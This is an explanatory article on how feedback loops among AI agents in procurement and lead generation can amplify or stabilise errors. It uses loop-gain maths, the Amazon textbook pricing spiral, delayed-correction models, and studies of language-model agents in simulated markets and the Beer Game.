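# Feedback loops among AI agents in procurement and lead generation

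## Where are the feedback loops in AI-run procurement and lead generation?

Procurement is the work of buying what a company needs, from estimating how much it will use to checking what the supplier delivered. Lead generation is the search for leads, the people or companies that might become customers. Some companies now give parts of this work to AI agents. An agent is software built on a language model or other learned model that chooses and carries out actions, such as placing an order or sending an email. With a chatbot, a person writes each prompt, reads the answer and works out what to do next. *Flowr* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as running that whole cycle without a person at each step. A few companies have begun to connect agents in multi-agent workflows, which are business processes whose steps are divided among several agents that pass work, data or instructions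 to one another.

A feedback loop exists when a system's output returns, directly or through the world, as part of its later input. Agents that share a process can form one, because what one agent does changes what the others receive next, and their responses can change what the first agent receives later. A reinforcing loop pushes a deviation further in the same direction, the way a bestseller list raises the sales of the books already on it. A balancing loop pushes a deviation back towards a target. For example, a storeroom orders more stock when its shelves run low. Delay can make a balancing loop overshoot, because a buyer who forgets the goods already on the way will keep ordering and end up with too much stock.

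*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes the general worry that each agent's actions change the environment and the behaviour of other agents, and that both changes affect what the first agent does next. An agent can therefore work as intended when tested alone and still contribute to harm in a group. The paper's best-known example is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes while trading algorithms reacted to one another. Later studies concluded that the algorithms contributed to the fall but did not cause it. The paper argues that such crashes are distinctive because they happen too fast for people to react. The comparison therefore suits automated bidding for advertisements better than buying goods, where a delivery takes days. The paper also acknowledges that research on these dynamics has mostly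 dealt with small, abstract games and simple learning algorithms.

### How far companies have gone

Complete multi-agent workflows seem to be uncommon, though the evidence is thin. In early 2025 Hammond and colleagues called groups of advanced agents "still relatively rare". A year later, *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) reported that most applications of language models in supply chains gave a single model one narrow task, such as forecasting demand. The consultancy BCG also says that AI in procurement typically supports workflows that people run. BCG sells the redesign of those workflows, so it has a reason to portray current practice as inadequate, but its description agrees with the academic work. Its figures for what agents achieve deserve less trust. It claims cost savings of 8 to 15 per cent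 without naming a company, and its claim that redesign can free 60 per cent of buyers' capacity comes from its own modelling.

AI may be furthest along in negotiation, though that is only one step of a procurement workflow. The trade-press article *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone run AI negotiators at scale and that the resulting contracts are binding.

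On the selling side, the numbers come from vendors. Anthropic (2026) compared a sample of its business traffic from February 2026 with one from three months earlier and found that the share going to sales and outreach automation, which includes researching whether leads are worth pursuing and drafting cold emails, had at least doubled. Anthropic did not give the share itself, so it may have doubled from a very small base. Salesforce, which both sells and uses AI sales agents, counted 68,000 leads re-engaged and 156,000 emails from the start in July to 1 October. Those figures measure activity rather than sales.

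### A procurement workflow

Bandara and colleagues built Flowr as a proof of concept with a large supermarket chain. It divides restocking among six agents. A forecasting agent predicts sales of each product in each shop. A stock-monitoring agent compares the forecast with what is on the shelves and flags shortages. An ordering agent works out quantities, picks a supplier and drafts the purchase order. Another agent deals with suppliers, another plans deliveries from the distribution centre to the shops, and the sixth monitors all the stages for anomalies. A manager has to approve the purchase orders and delivery plans.

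Flowr's agents buy from an established network of suppliers. Deloitte's *Emergence of multiagentic AI in S&P* (the initials stand for sourcing and procurement) sketches a wider design, with groups of agents for finding suppliers, contracting and judging suppliers' performance. It is a consultancy's blueprint, with no evidence of use attached. Put together, the two give a workflow of roughly this shape:

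| Step | What the agent reads | What it changes | Where the change turns up later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand forecast | Past sales, holidays, promotions | Expected sales per product and shop | Shortage signals and order quantities |
| Supplier search | Product needs, expected volume, supplier ratings | The shortlist | The set of firms that can quote at all |
| Quotation | Prices, delivery times, minimum quantities | The ranking of offers | The opening position in negotiation |
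| Negotiation | Offers, price history, budget | Price and terms | The price history behind the next negotiation |
| Order | Forecast, stock, goods on the way, terms | Goods on the way; the supplier's order book | The next stock calculation; the supplier's own forecast |
| Delivery | Confirmed shipments, stock in each shop | What is on the shelf | What customers can buy, and so the next sales record |
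| Supplier rating | Lateness, defects, price paid | The supplier's score | The next supplier search |

The problems start in the last column, for example on the route from delivery back to forecast. A forecasting agent reads sales, which understate demand whenever a shelf runs empty. Suppose customers want 70 fresh salads on one day and 100 on the next, unsold salads are thrown away, and the agent always stocks the average of recent sales. It starts at 85, the true average demand. The shop then sells 70 on slow days and 85 on busy ones, which averages about 78, so the agent stocks 78. The next average is about 74. The order keeps falling towards 70 and stays there, although demand hasn't changed. A record of when the shelf ran out would let the agent correct for this. Bandara and colleagues list sales, loyalty-card histories, calendars and outside signals among their forecasting agent's inputs,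 but no such record.

Supplier ratings can preserve an error in a similar way. Two late deliveries lower a supplier's score, the next search leaves that supplier out, and without orders the supplier can't raise its score by delivering on time. A manager who approves each order would probably catch one for 7,000 salads, but would have little reason to object to one for 74 when the attached forecast agrees with it.

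### A lead-generation workflow

A company can assemble this workflow from products already on the market. For example, it could advertise through Google, capture and contact leads with Salesforce's agents, and rank them with Microsoft's Dynamics 365 Sales.

In advertising, the first step, Google's automated bidding uses a goal that the advertiser has chosen, such as "qualified lead", and the record of which advertisements have led to it. It adjusts the advertiser's bids, which affects who sees the advertisement and who reaches the next step. Google's *Best practices for generating high-quality leads* advises choosing a goal that customers have reached at least 15 times in the past 30 days, so the bidding may be based on few cases.

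When a visitor clicks, Salesforce's web agent then reads their messages, judges whether they are worth pursuing, creates a lead record and books a meeting with a seller. Every later step depends on that record. The scoring model uses it, along with data on the contact and the contact's company, to score the lead. In Microsoft's example, Lead A scores 80 and Lead B scores 50, which means A is more likely to become a sales opportunity. The score affects which lead gets attention without changing the leads themselves.

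In the next stage, outreach, Salesforce's email agent reads the prospect's record, writes a first message and follows up if the prospect doesn't answer. When the prospect replies, the agent estimates their interest, sends a meeting link and copies in a human seller. It also records its activity in the lead's history, where the seller, or another agent with access, will read it.

Results then return to both the advertising system and the lead-scoring model. After a sale, the company uploads its results, and Google matches the customers' scrambled contact details to the campaign that brought them in. Google's *Upgrade offline conversion import to enhanced conversion for leads* describes this as a way to improve bidding. The scoring model gets its results earlier, when a seller either turns the lead into a sales opportunity or rejects it. By default, the model retrains on the company's latest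 leads every 15 days.

Microsoft keeps the model's own past scores out of its training data, which removes the shortest feedback loop. A longer one remains, since the scores influence whom the sellers call, the calls influence which leads turn into opportunities, and those leads become examples of good ones in the next round of training. A retrained version goes live automatically if it reaches 95 per cent of the current version's accuracy, or if the current version is more than three months old. Because the accuracy test compares each new version only with the one before it, small losses could add up. Six retrainings, each just inside the limit, would leave 0.95⁶, or about 74 per cent, of the original accuracy. That is a worst case, and Microsoft says that retraining typically improves accuracy.

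### Four ways back to the input

One feedback loop runs through stock and orders, which carry the effects of early decisions into later ones. Long and colleagues simulated a supply chain in which language-model agents played retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Small early differences in ordering changed stocks, unfilled orders and shipments in transit, and the agents had to make later decisions under those changed conditions. The loop doesn't require the agents to talk to each other or to learn.

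A loop through training data is slower. The scoring model above is affected by its own rankings only after sellers accept or reject the leads it ranked and the model is retrained, which may take weeks. The delay gives people time to notice the loop, but it also makes a symptom harder to trace to its cause.

Feedback can travel much faster through messages between agents. In Deloitte's design, a central agent called an orchestrator assigns work and passes information around, while Flowr's agents hand structured results directly to one another. In a small experiment on how repeated handling affects information, Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles. After each rewrite, they checked how many factual questions the text still answered correctly. The rate fell from about 96 per cent to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite. GPT-3.5 is an old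 model, and a request for a humorous version encourages distortion in a way that a purchase order doesn't. The experiment also tested a chain, in which errors accumulate but never return to the start. The chain becomes a loop if, say, a supplier agent's report of a shortage prompts a larger order, which then leads to another report of a shortage.

The remaining kind of loop runs through other firms' reactions, and it is the hardest to inspect because half of it is inside another firm. For example, a buyer's order changes a supplier's prices, and a higher bid for an advertisement draws a higher bid from a rival. Hammond and colleagues mention two simple pricing programs on Amazon that reacted to each other in 2011 until both offered a biology textbook for about $24 million. They also cite work by Paes Leme and others (2024) on automated bidders in second-price auctions, where the winner pays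 the runner-up's bid. The best strategy in such an auction is to bid what the item is worth to the bidder, but the bidders' adjustments to one another can be unstable and never settle on that amount.

One deviation can spread through several of these routes. For example, a successful advertising campaign raises sales, higher sales raise the forecast, and the procurement agents order more stock because of customers the lead-generation agents found.

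### What "runaway self-optimisation" means

The phrase has no settled meaning, and writers use similar terms for quite different problems. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes runaway processes as ones that feedback loops accelerate, typically because several agents interact, and counts some of them as welcome, such as faster invention. *What Is a Runaway Agent?*, a glossary entry from the software vendor JumpCloud, describes an agent that never meets its stopping condition. *Runaway Loop (AI)*, from the security vendor PointGuard AI, covers repeated retries, endless planning and mounting costs as well as feedback. The term "optimization instability" is closer to the "self-optimisation" half of the phrase. CLAI's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026) uses it for agents that get worse as they try to improve themselves, although its evidence comes from clinical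 systems.

A system self-optimises when it changes its own prompts, rules, memory, budget allocation or model weights to raise a measured score. Self-optimisation can be called runaway when these changes are part of a feedback loop that makes a deviation grow until a limit, a person or a breakdown stops it. For example, an agent might move advertising money each week to whichever campaign produced the most completed forms. The extra money brings that campaign more forms, so the agent gives it still more money, without checking whether the people who fill them in ever buy anything.

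Runaway growth and harmful learning can each occur without the other. In Hammond and colleagues' mathematical description, only the actions and the state of the environment vary over time when agents are non-adaptive, while adaptive agents' strategies vary too. A deviation in orders or prices can keep growing under rules that never change, and a scoring model can learn to favour the wrong sort of customer and then remain stable. Clearing the surplus stock or resetting the price may be enough to restart a system with fixed rules until the next disturbance, but it doesn't correct a badly trained model. Whether a deviation grows depends on the loop gain, the factor by which one trip round the loop multiplies it.

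## When does a feedback loop run away instead of settling?

If a loop has a gain of g, a deviation of size d becomes g × d after one trip round the loop and gⁿ × d after n trips. With a gain of 0.5, a deviation of 100 units shrinks to about 3 after five trips. With a gain of 1.5, it grows to about 760. A negative gain sends the deviation to the other side of the target on each trip, and whether it shrinks or grows depends on the gain's absolute value.

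### The $23 million book

The clearest example is the pair of Amazon pricing programs mentioned earlier. Michael Eisen (2011), in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, describes how a researcher in his laboratory went to buy the textbook *The Making of a Fly* and found two new copies for sale, each for well over a million dollars. Eisen watched the page and worked out the two sellers' pricing rules. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. A few hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

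Each rule makes some sense alone. Profnath presumably wanted to be the cheapest by a tiny margin. Eisen's guess is that bordeebook didn't own the book and needed enough margin to buy a copy elsewhere if someone ordered it. But the gain of the whole loop is the product of the two multipliers:

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

Both prices therefore rose by about 26.8 per cent a round. At one round a day, they doubled about every 2.9 days (ln 2 / ln 1.2684).

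The published prices closely match this growth rate. A press report in the AI Incident Database gives bordeebook's first observed price as $2,198,177.95. Ten rounds of growth by a factor of 1.2684 bring that to about $23.7 million, and the actual peak was $23,698,655.93. January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011), quoting CNN, dates Eisen's observations to the ten days from 8 to 18 April.

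On 19 April profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. If the spiral had started from roughly that level and grown at the same pace, it would have taken about 41 days to reach the price that Eisen's laboratory first saw. Nobody stopped it for another ten days. Accounts differ on who did: UPI (2011) reported Eisen's view that an Amazon worker had probably corrected the prices, while The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) credits profnath. Whoever stopped it must also have changed or switched off a pricing rule. Bordeebook's new price was still 1.27059 times profnath's, so its program was evidently still running. If profnath's program had resumed unchanged, the book's price would have passed a million dollars again in 38 days.

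To stop the growth, the sellers needed the product of their two multipliers to be below 1. If profnath's rule stayed the same, bordeebook's multiplier would have had to be below 1/0.9983, or about 1.0017, so it could have charged only about 0.17 per cent more than profnath. If bordeebook's rule stayed the same, profnath would have had to undercut it by more than 21 per cent. For example, if profnath's multiplier were 0.75, the product would be about 0.953 and both prices would fall by 4.7 per cent a round.

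The two prices would then keep falling towards zero, because each is only a multiple of the other. A loop with a gain below 1 settles, but it settles at a sensible level only if something anchors it, such as what a seller would have to pay for the book.

A gain below 1 can also magnify a recurring error. If a forecasting tool adds 10 surplus units every week and nine-tenths of the existing surplus carries over into the next week (a gain of 0.9), the surplus climbs towards 10/(1 − 0.9), or 100 units. With a gain of 0.5, it would level off at 20 units.

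### Corrections that arrive late

Balancing loops can run away too, if they correct too strongly or too late. Suppose a shop has too much stock and an agent changes each order to remove a fraction k of the error e. If the agent acts on the current error, the rule is

eₜ₊₁ = eₜ − k·eₜ = (1 − k)·eₜ

The error shrinks toward zero when k is between 0 and 2, because 1 − k is then between −1 and 1. When k is between 1 and 2, the agent overcorrects every time, but each overshoot is smaller than the last.

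Now suppose that the stock report is one period old. The rule becomes

eₜ₊₁ = eₜ − k·eₜ₋₁

and the error dies out only for k between 0 and 1. The reason is that solutions of this rule grow or shrink according to the roots of z² − z + k = 0. Once k exceeds ¼, the two roots are complex numbers of size √k, so the swings shrink when k is below 1 and grow when it is above. Here is what happens when a surplus of 100 units appears in period 0, with no error before it:

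| Period | k = 1.5, current error | k = 1.5, previous error | k = 0.5, previous error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | −50 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 25 | −50 | 50 |
| 3 | −12.5 | −200 | 0 |
| 4 | 6.3 | −125 | −25 |
| 5 | −3.1 | 175 | −25 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 362.5 | −12.5 |
| 7 | −0.8 | 100 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.4 | −443.8 | 6.3 |

In the third column, the agent does nothing in period 1 because the old report shows no surplus. It then keeps cutting orders after the surplus is gone. The error returns to 100 in period 7, which could look like recovery, but falls to −444 in period 8.

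The longer the delay, the smaller k must be for the loop to settle. *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Itkin, 2026) gives the general limit for this kind of rule. With a delay of δ periods, k must stay below 2 sin(π/(4δ + 2)). The limit is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one period, 0.62 with two, 0.45 with three and 0.28 with five.

Because δ counts decisions, not days, an agent that acts more often can destabilise a process that a slower buyer kept under control. A buyer who reviews stock weekly, with information a week old, can safely correct half the error each time, since the limit is a correction of 1, or the whole error. For an agent that applies the same rule every day, the delay is seven periods and the limit falls to about 0.21, so correcting half the error each day makes the swings grow. The agent has to make smaller corrections or keep track of orders already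 on the way. Failing to count those orders is one cause of the bullwhip effect, in which orders become more variable as they pass from shop to factory.

A better model doesn't necessarily shorten the delay. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, a 2026 paper on the software that surrounds a model and feeds it context, defines "control lag" as the number of steps between detecting an anomaly and getting a correction to the model. It argues that a more capable model may cause fewer anomalies, but that the surrounding software determines the lag. That seems right for an agent waiting for last week's delivery record, since a more capable model wouldn't make the record arrive sooner.

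### What brings a runaway to a stop

Growth in a runaway loop eventually stops, for example when an advertising agent runs out of budget, a buying agent empties its supplier's stock, or a factory reaches capacity. Sometimes it stops only when a person notices. The Amazon loop needed a person because its prices had no upper limit and, in Eisen's reconstruction of the rules, neither pricing program used sales as an input. Buyers could choose used copies, which started at $35.54, but the programs did not respond to the lack of buyers at their own prices. Eisen also pointed out that neither program had a "sanity check" on its prices.

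A feedback loop saturates when it reaches a limit and further pushing has no effect. Saturation stops the growth but may leave the error in place. In the earlier example, an advertising agent favours the campaign with the most completed forms. If that campaign starts with a tenth of the budget and its share grows as fast as the book's price did, it will have the whole budget within ten rounds. The allocation then stops changing, and a dashboard that flags sudden changes will show nothing wrong, even if the campaign brings in few customers.

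A balancing loop that saturates can keep swinging. Suppose the shop in the third column normally orders 100 units a week and its lorry holds 200, so an order can be at most 100 units above or below the usual amount. The weekly error then repeats every six weeks as 100, 100, 0, −100, −100, 0, which gives the shop two weeks with 100 units too many and two with 100 too few. The shop keeps paying for storage and losing sales, but its total order over the six weeks is exactly the usual amount, so a manager who reads only the totals would miss the problem.

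Itkin found the same pattern in a simulated network of ten agents, where a limit on the strength of each correction took the place of the lorry. For delays of one, two and three periods, the swings began at about the correction strength predicted by the linear model without a limit. The linear model can therefore predict where swings begin, even when a limit determines how large they get.

### Two connected systems

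When a supplier or a rival runs half of the loop, a company can still reason about the whole with the small-gain condition, which George Zames proved in 1966. It needs only a bound on each half. Suppose that each system, taken alone, produces an output no larger than a fixed multiple of its input. If the two multiples have a product below 1, then connecting the systems can't make a limited disturbance grow without limit. In symbols, with u for input, y for output and ‖ ‖ for the size of a signal over time:

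‖y₁‖ ≤ γ₁‖u₁‖ and ‖y₂‖ ≤ γ₂‖u₂‖, with γ₁γ₂ < 1

For example, a supplier's agent might lengthen its quoted delivery time by at most 1.1 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in orders, while the buyer's agent orders at most 0.8 per cent more for every 1 per cent rise in delivery time. The product of these two sensitivities is 0.88, so the loop settles. However, a lasting disturbance can still grow to 1/(1 − 0.88), or about eight times its original size.

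The small-gain condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a loop that fails it may still be stable. Suppose one agent moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new figure, and another answers any error in the estimate with a figure three times as large in the opposite direction. Their gains are 1 and 3, so the product is 3, well above 1. Yet each round leaves 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 of the error, so the error soon disappears. If the second agent pushes in the same direction instead, each round leaves 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 times the error, and the error grows. The condition doesn't distinguish the two cases because it uses only the size of each agent's response, not its direction. A company that relied on it alone would therefore reject some stable workflows.

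### Do language-model agents have a loop gain?

Bordeebook's multiplier was constant to six decimal places, but a language model can answer the same question differently twice, and its answers depend on what else is in its context. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, treats the model's mistakes as noise from outside the loop. It can then use standard results to show that limited noise causes limited deviations in a stable system. Treating mistakes as outside noise is reasonable for a model that occasionally misreads an invoice. It's much less so when an agent's mistake enters the record that the agent reads next, because the noise then depends on the state of the loop.

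Experiments partly support the linear models. Itkin had groups of agents estimate numbers, and the prompt told them to follow corrections calculated by an outside program. Each correction was half the error, using either the current error or the error from five rounds earlier. The formula puts the limit on the fraction corrected at 2 without the delay and about 0.28 with it, so the estimates should settle only without the delay. With the delay, the estimates overshot the true value in both directions in 96 to 100 per cent of runs for five of the six AI models tested, and in 58 per cent for the sixth. Without the delay, this happened in at most 4 per cent of runs.

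Since the program supplied the rule, this mainly shows that agents can pass on a delayed correction accurately enough to reproduce its instability. In a separate test with 400 factual questions, another language model did the checking. Itkin couldn't establish whether delay made the errors more variable in that test, because the agents often declined to answer and left many rounds without an error to measure.

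Simulated markets come closer to agents that choose their own responses. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025) describes experiments from 2024 with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in which six agents forecast a price for 50 rounds. In one version, a high average forecast lowered the price, as when farmers expect a good price and plant too much. If every agent repeated the last price, the loop gain would be −20/21, or about −0.95, and the price would swing around its resting point of 60, with the error shrinking by about 5 per cent each round. GPT-4 agents settled faster, in 10 to 15 rounds, when they could see their last three or five answers. When they could see only the last one, they didn't settle. The market equation was the same in both cases, so the amount of memory determined whether the loop was stable.

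The researchers also fitted a linear rule to each agent's forecasts. Agents followed price trends in markets where high forecasts raised the price, but hardly at all in markets where high forecasts lowered it. The prompts described the type of market, and the price histories also differed, so either could have changed the rule. Either way, a gain measured in one type of market would have been wrong in the other. Random variation also mattered. One GPT-3.5 price bubble stopped growing when an agent submitted a forecast 2.5 euros below its previous one, even though its written reasoning predicted a further rise.

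Newer models haven't removed the problem. *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in a market where the price equals the sum of the average forecast and 3, divided by 1.05. The resting point is again 60, and if agents simply repeat the last price, the gain is about 0.95, which is stable. Agents have to forecast two periods beyond the last price they know. If they all add the latest price change to that price once, the swings still die out. If they add it twice, once for each period, the price's deviation from 60 eventually grows by about 80 per cent a period.

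When all six agents used the same model, four of the models formed bubbles in every run, and a fifth did so in 40 per cent of runs. A cap of 1,000 on forecasts limited the price to about 955, almost 16 times its resting value of 60. With o3-mini, the price then took nearly 14 periods on average to fall to half its peak, so the damage continued long after the price stopped rising. Three other models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash, stayed at or very near 60.

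That offers little reassurance because companies can't choose every agent in the loop. When Saxena and colleagues put six different models in one market, about half of the 50 runs produced a bubble, although only two of the six models formed bubbles on their own. In 12 per cent of the runs, the first 25 periods were fairly calm and the bubble came later, so a calm trial period would not have ruled one out. The steady models changed their behaviour in response to the others. Placed among five trend-followers, both GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash began with forecasts of 60 and then started following the trend. Gemini-3-Flash earned more, about 536 points a period against 320, and made the swings sharper, while GPT-5 Mini dampened them. Rewarding each agent for its own results may therefore raise the gain of the loop they share.

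By contrast, *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports that agents usually traded close to an asset's underlying value in both single-model and mixed markets, whereas people tend to create bubbles. The results of the two studies may differ because of the models or the market design. Both studies simulate financial markets, so neither provides an estimate of feedback gain that a grocery buyer could use.

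When agents switch between rules, testing each rule separately isn't enough. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, argue that adaptation, switching and delay have to be analysed together once an agent controls them itself. For example, suppose rule A halves the errors in stock and advertising each round, but also adds twice the old advertising error to the stock error. Rule B also halves both errors, but adds twice the old stock error to the advertising error. Both errors die out under either rule alone. But if the agents alternate between the rules, starting with A, an advertising error of 1 with no initial stock error grows to about 19 in four rounds.

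Even without switching, a varying gain makes short tests misleading. Suppose the gain in each round is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.6. One round at each gain multiplies a deviation by 0.8, so the deviation usually shrinks over time. But the average gain is 1.05, so after 20 rounds the average deviation is about 2.7 times its original size. Roughly a quarter of runs end with a larger deviation than they started with, and a few very large deviations account for most of the average. A company that ran such a workflow three times, for 20 rounds each, would have about a 40 per cent chance of seeing the deviation shrink every time.

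## Why do ordering agents amplify small changes in demand?

A supply chain is a series of balancing loops in which each firm's orders are its supplier's demand. In the bullwhip effect, orders vary more at each step up the chain because each firm adds variation of its own. People caused this effect long before AI agents did, and the agents make at least one of the same mistakes.

### The Beer Game

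Business schools teach the bullwhip effect with the Beer Game, a simulation from the 1960s. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, the players decide only how many cases of beer to order from the next firm up the chain, or, for the factory, how many to produce. In a typical version, a case in stock costs 0.50 a week and a case owed to a buyer costs 1.00. An order takes a week to reach the supplier, and the delivery takes two more. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and the players can't talk to one another. Customers buy 4 cases a week for the first four weeks and 8 a week after that.

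That single step in demand is enough to cause trouble. Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, found that players' orders swung widely, and he described their behaviour with a simple rule:

order = expected sales + a(S* − S) + b(G* − G)

S is the stock on hand and G is the amount on order but not yet delivered. The starred letters are the desired levels, and a and b are the fractions of each gap between actual and desired levels that the player tries to close in one week. A firm that sells 1,000 units a week and waits six weeks for delivery needs 6,000 units on order.

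Sterman's players paid too little attention to what they already had on order. He compares them to a hungry restaurant customer who orders another dinner each time the waiter passes because the first hasn't arrived. A Beer Game player who is 12 cases short, waits three weeks for delivery and ignores what is on order would order 12 extra cases three times and end up with 24 too many. Most players also blamed outside events for swings their own orders had caused, and Sterman suspected this kept them from learning.

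Some amplification happens without any mistake. If weekly sales rise from 4 cases to 8 and delivery takes three weeks, the amount on order has to rise from 12 cases to 24, so even a retailer with perfect judgement will order more than 8 a week for a while. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) traced the bullwhip effect to four ordinary practices: forecasting from the orders a firm receives, combining small orders into large ones, stocking up when prices are low, and asking for more than is needed when goods are scarce.

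Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, removed these operational causes in an experiment with people and told every player the distribution of demand. The bullwhip effect still appeared, so the players' own judgement must have contributed to it.

### What a forecast adds

Forecasting is the easiest of the four practices to put into numbers. Suppose a retailer predicts sales from the average of the last p weeks and wants enough beer, on the shelf and on order, to cover L weeks. Each week it orders what it has just sold, plus any change in that target. If D is the number of cases sold in a week, the order is

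qₜ = Dₜ + (L/p)(Dₜ − Dₜ₋ₚ) = (1 + L/p)Dₜ − (L/p)Dₜ₋ₚ

When sales in different weeks are independent, the variances of the two terms add up:

Var(q)/Var(D) = (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

*Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain* (Chen, Drezner and colleagues, 2000) gives this expression as a lower bound, because a retailer that also adjusts its safety stock adds more variation. *The Bullwhip Effect in the AR(1) Demand Structure* (Michna, 2014) derives it as an equality.

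With L = 2 and p = 5, the ratio is 2.12. If three firms each forecast from the orders they receive, the bound is 2.12³, or about 9.5. If all three forecast from customer sales instead, their delays add up to 6 and the ratio is 1 + 12/5 + 72/25, or about 6.3. Sharing sales data removes about a third of the variance, but most of the amplification remains because each firm still adjusts its stock to cover its own delay.

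The table shows what happens when customers who normally buy 10 cases a week buy 15 for one week. It leaves out the time orders take to travel, and every order in the weeks between those shown is 10 cases.

| | Week of the rise | 5 weeks later | 10 weeks later | 15 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers buy | 15 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Retailer orders | 17 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Wholesaler orders | 19.8 | 4.4 | 10.8 | 10 |
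| Distributor orders | 23.7 | −1.8 | 13.4 | 9.7 |
| Distributor orders, with shared sales data | 21 | 4 | 10 | 10 |

The five extra sales raise the retailer's average by one case, so it wants two more cases in stock and orders 17. Five weeks later, the busy week drops out of the average and the retailer orders 8. The distributor's negative order would mean sending beer back, but a real distributor would probably order nothing.

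In this example, the variance of the distributor's orders is about 13.5 times that of customer sales, which is above the lower bound of 9.5. This happens because each firm follows an unusually large order with an unusually small one five weeks later, and the next firm's forecast compares exactly those two weeks.

The chain amplifies the change, but these swings die out after 15 weeks. Averaging demand over more weeks would make them smaller. With p = 20, the ratio for one firm falls to 1.22, but the firm then takes 20 weeks to recognise the full size of a lasting change in demand.

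### Thirty runs of the same game

Long and colleagues gave all four positions in the Beer Game to language-model agents. They ran the 25-week game 30 times for each of three models, with the same prompt and the same customer demand every time. A fixed ordering formula would have produced 30 identical games. The agents' results differed a great deal, as the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) shows:

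| Model | Mean cost | Coefficient of variation | Highest cost in 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 45% | 8,644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 52% | 8,912 |

Long and colleagues call the growth of such differences "agent bullwhip". The ordinary bullwhip effect concerns how much a firm's orders vary from week to week within one game. Agent bullwhip concerns how much its orders for the same week vary from one run to another. For firm k in week t, with the variance taken over the runs r, the ratio is

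Ψₖ(t) = Varᵣ(qₖ,ₜ) / Varᵣ(qₖ₋₁,ₜ)

A ratio above 1 means that orders vary more between runs at this firm than at the firm it supplies. Suppose the retailer orders 8 cases in half the runs and 10 in the other half, while the wholesaler orders 6 or 12 equally often. The variances are 1 and 9, so the ratio is 9. The term also covers growth over time, when a firm's orders vary more between runs in one week than in the week before.

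In Qwen-3 4B's games, the retailer's orders in week 15 were nearly the same in every run, while the distributor's and factory's varied widely. The distributor's orders also varied more between runs as the weeks passed. Seeing the costs of their decisions throughout didn't make the agents more consistent.

To find where the differences come from, Long and colleagues split the variance of an order in two:

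Var(q) = Var(E[q | D]) + E[Var(q | D)]

The first term is demand-driven and measures how much the average order changes when customer demand D changes. The second term is decision-driven and measures how much orders still differ when demand is the same.

Long and colleagues then had customers buy 4 cases every week, which makes the demand-driven term zero. Orders still differed between runs, modestly near the retailer and by larger amounts further up the chain and later in the game. The agents had therefore created the variation themselves. The result is presented as a chart without variance ratios, so it shows that the decision-driven part exists but not precisely how large it is.

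A simplified model in the same paper shows how small errors could grow. Each firm sets a target for its stock and gets it slightly wrong at random. If the target is 10 cases too high for one week, the firm orders 10 too many and then 10 too few, so the variance of the error counts twice. The orders then pass up the chain, and each firm multiplies their variance by at least

Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ²/(2 − λ)

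where θ is the number of weeks of sales that the target covers and λ is the weight that the forecast gives to the latest order. With θ = 3 and λ = 0.2, Γ is 2.6. If every firm's error has a variance of 1, the variance of the orders is 2 at the retailer and at least 56 at the factory. Very steady forecasts bring Γ close to 1, but the factory's variance would still be at least 8, since each of the four firms adds its own errors. Long and colleagues don't claim that language models follow this rule, so the numbers only illustrate the mechanism.

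### Why voting didn't help

A common way to make a language model more consistent is to ask it the same question several times and take the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and then 100 answers for every order. With 100 answers per order, a single game requires 10,000 answers instead of 100. The runs still differed substantially, and some orders were still extreme. Taking the median answer instead gave similar results.

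Their explanation is that the agents lack a sound ordering rule. An agent that overreacts to unfilled orders or forgets the goods already on their way will usually do so in most of its answers, so a vote among them selects the mistake. This explains high costs better than differences between runs, because an agent that made the same mistake every time would play the same way every time.

Close decisions may account for the rest, because voting is good at removing rare errors but can leave a close decision almost as unpredictable as before. Suppose 52 per cent of a model's answers are "8" and 48 per cent are "12". A vote of 100 answers would still choose 12 about a third of the time. Games with different votes would then have different stocks, so their agents would face different questions the following week.

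### The same mistake as people

In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents neglect goods on order as Sterman's players did. They ran each version of a 20-period Beer Game 32 times with DeepSeek and GPT models. In every period, customer demand was equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 8, yet orders became more variable up the chain.

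The researchers then estimated how strongly the stock on hand and the goods on order affected each order. An agent that accounted for both correctly would treat a case on order much like a case on the shelf, since both can meet future demand. In every configuration, the agents gave less weight to the goods on order than to the stock on hand.

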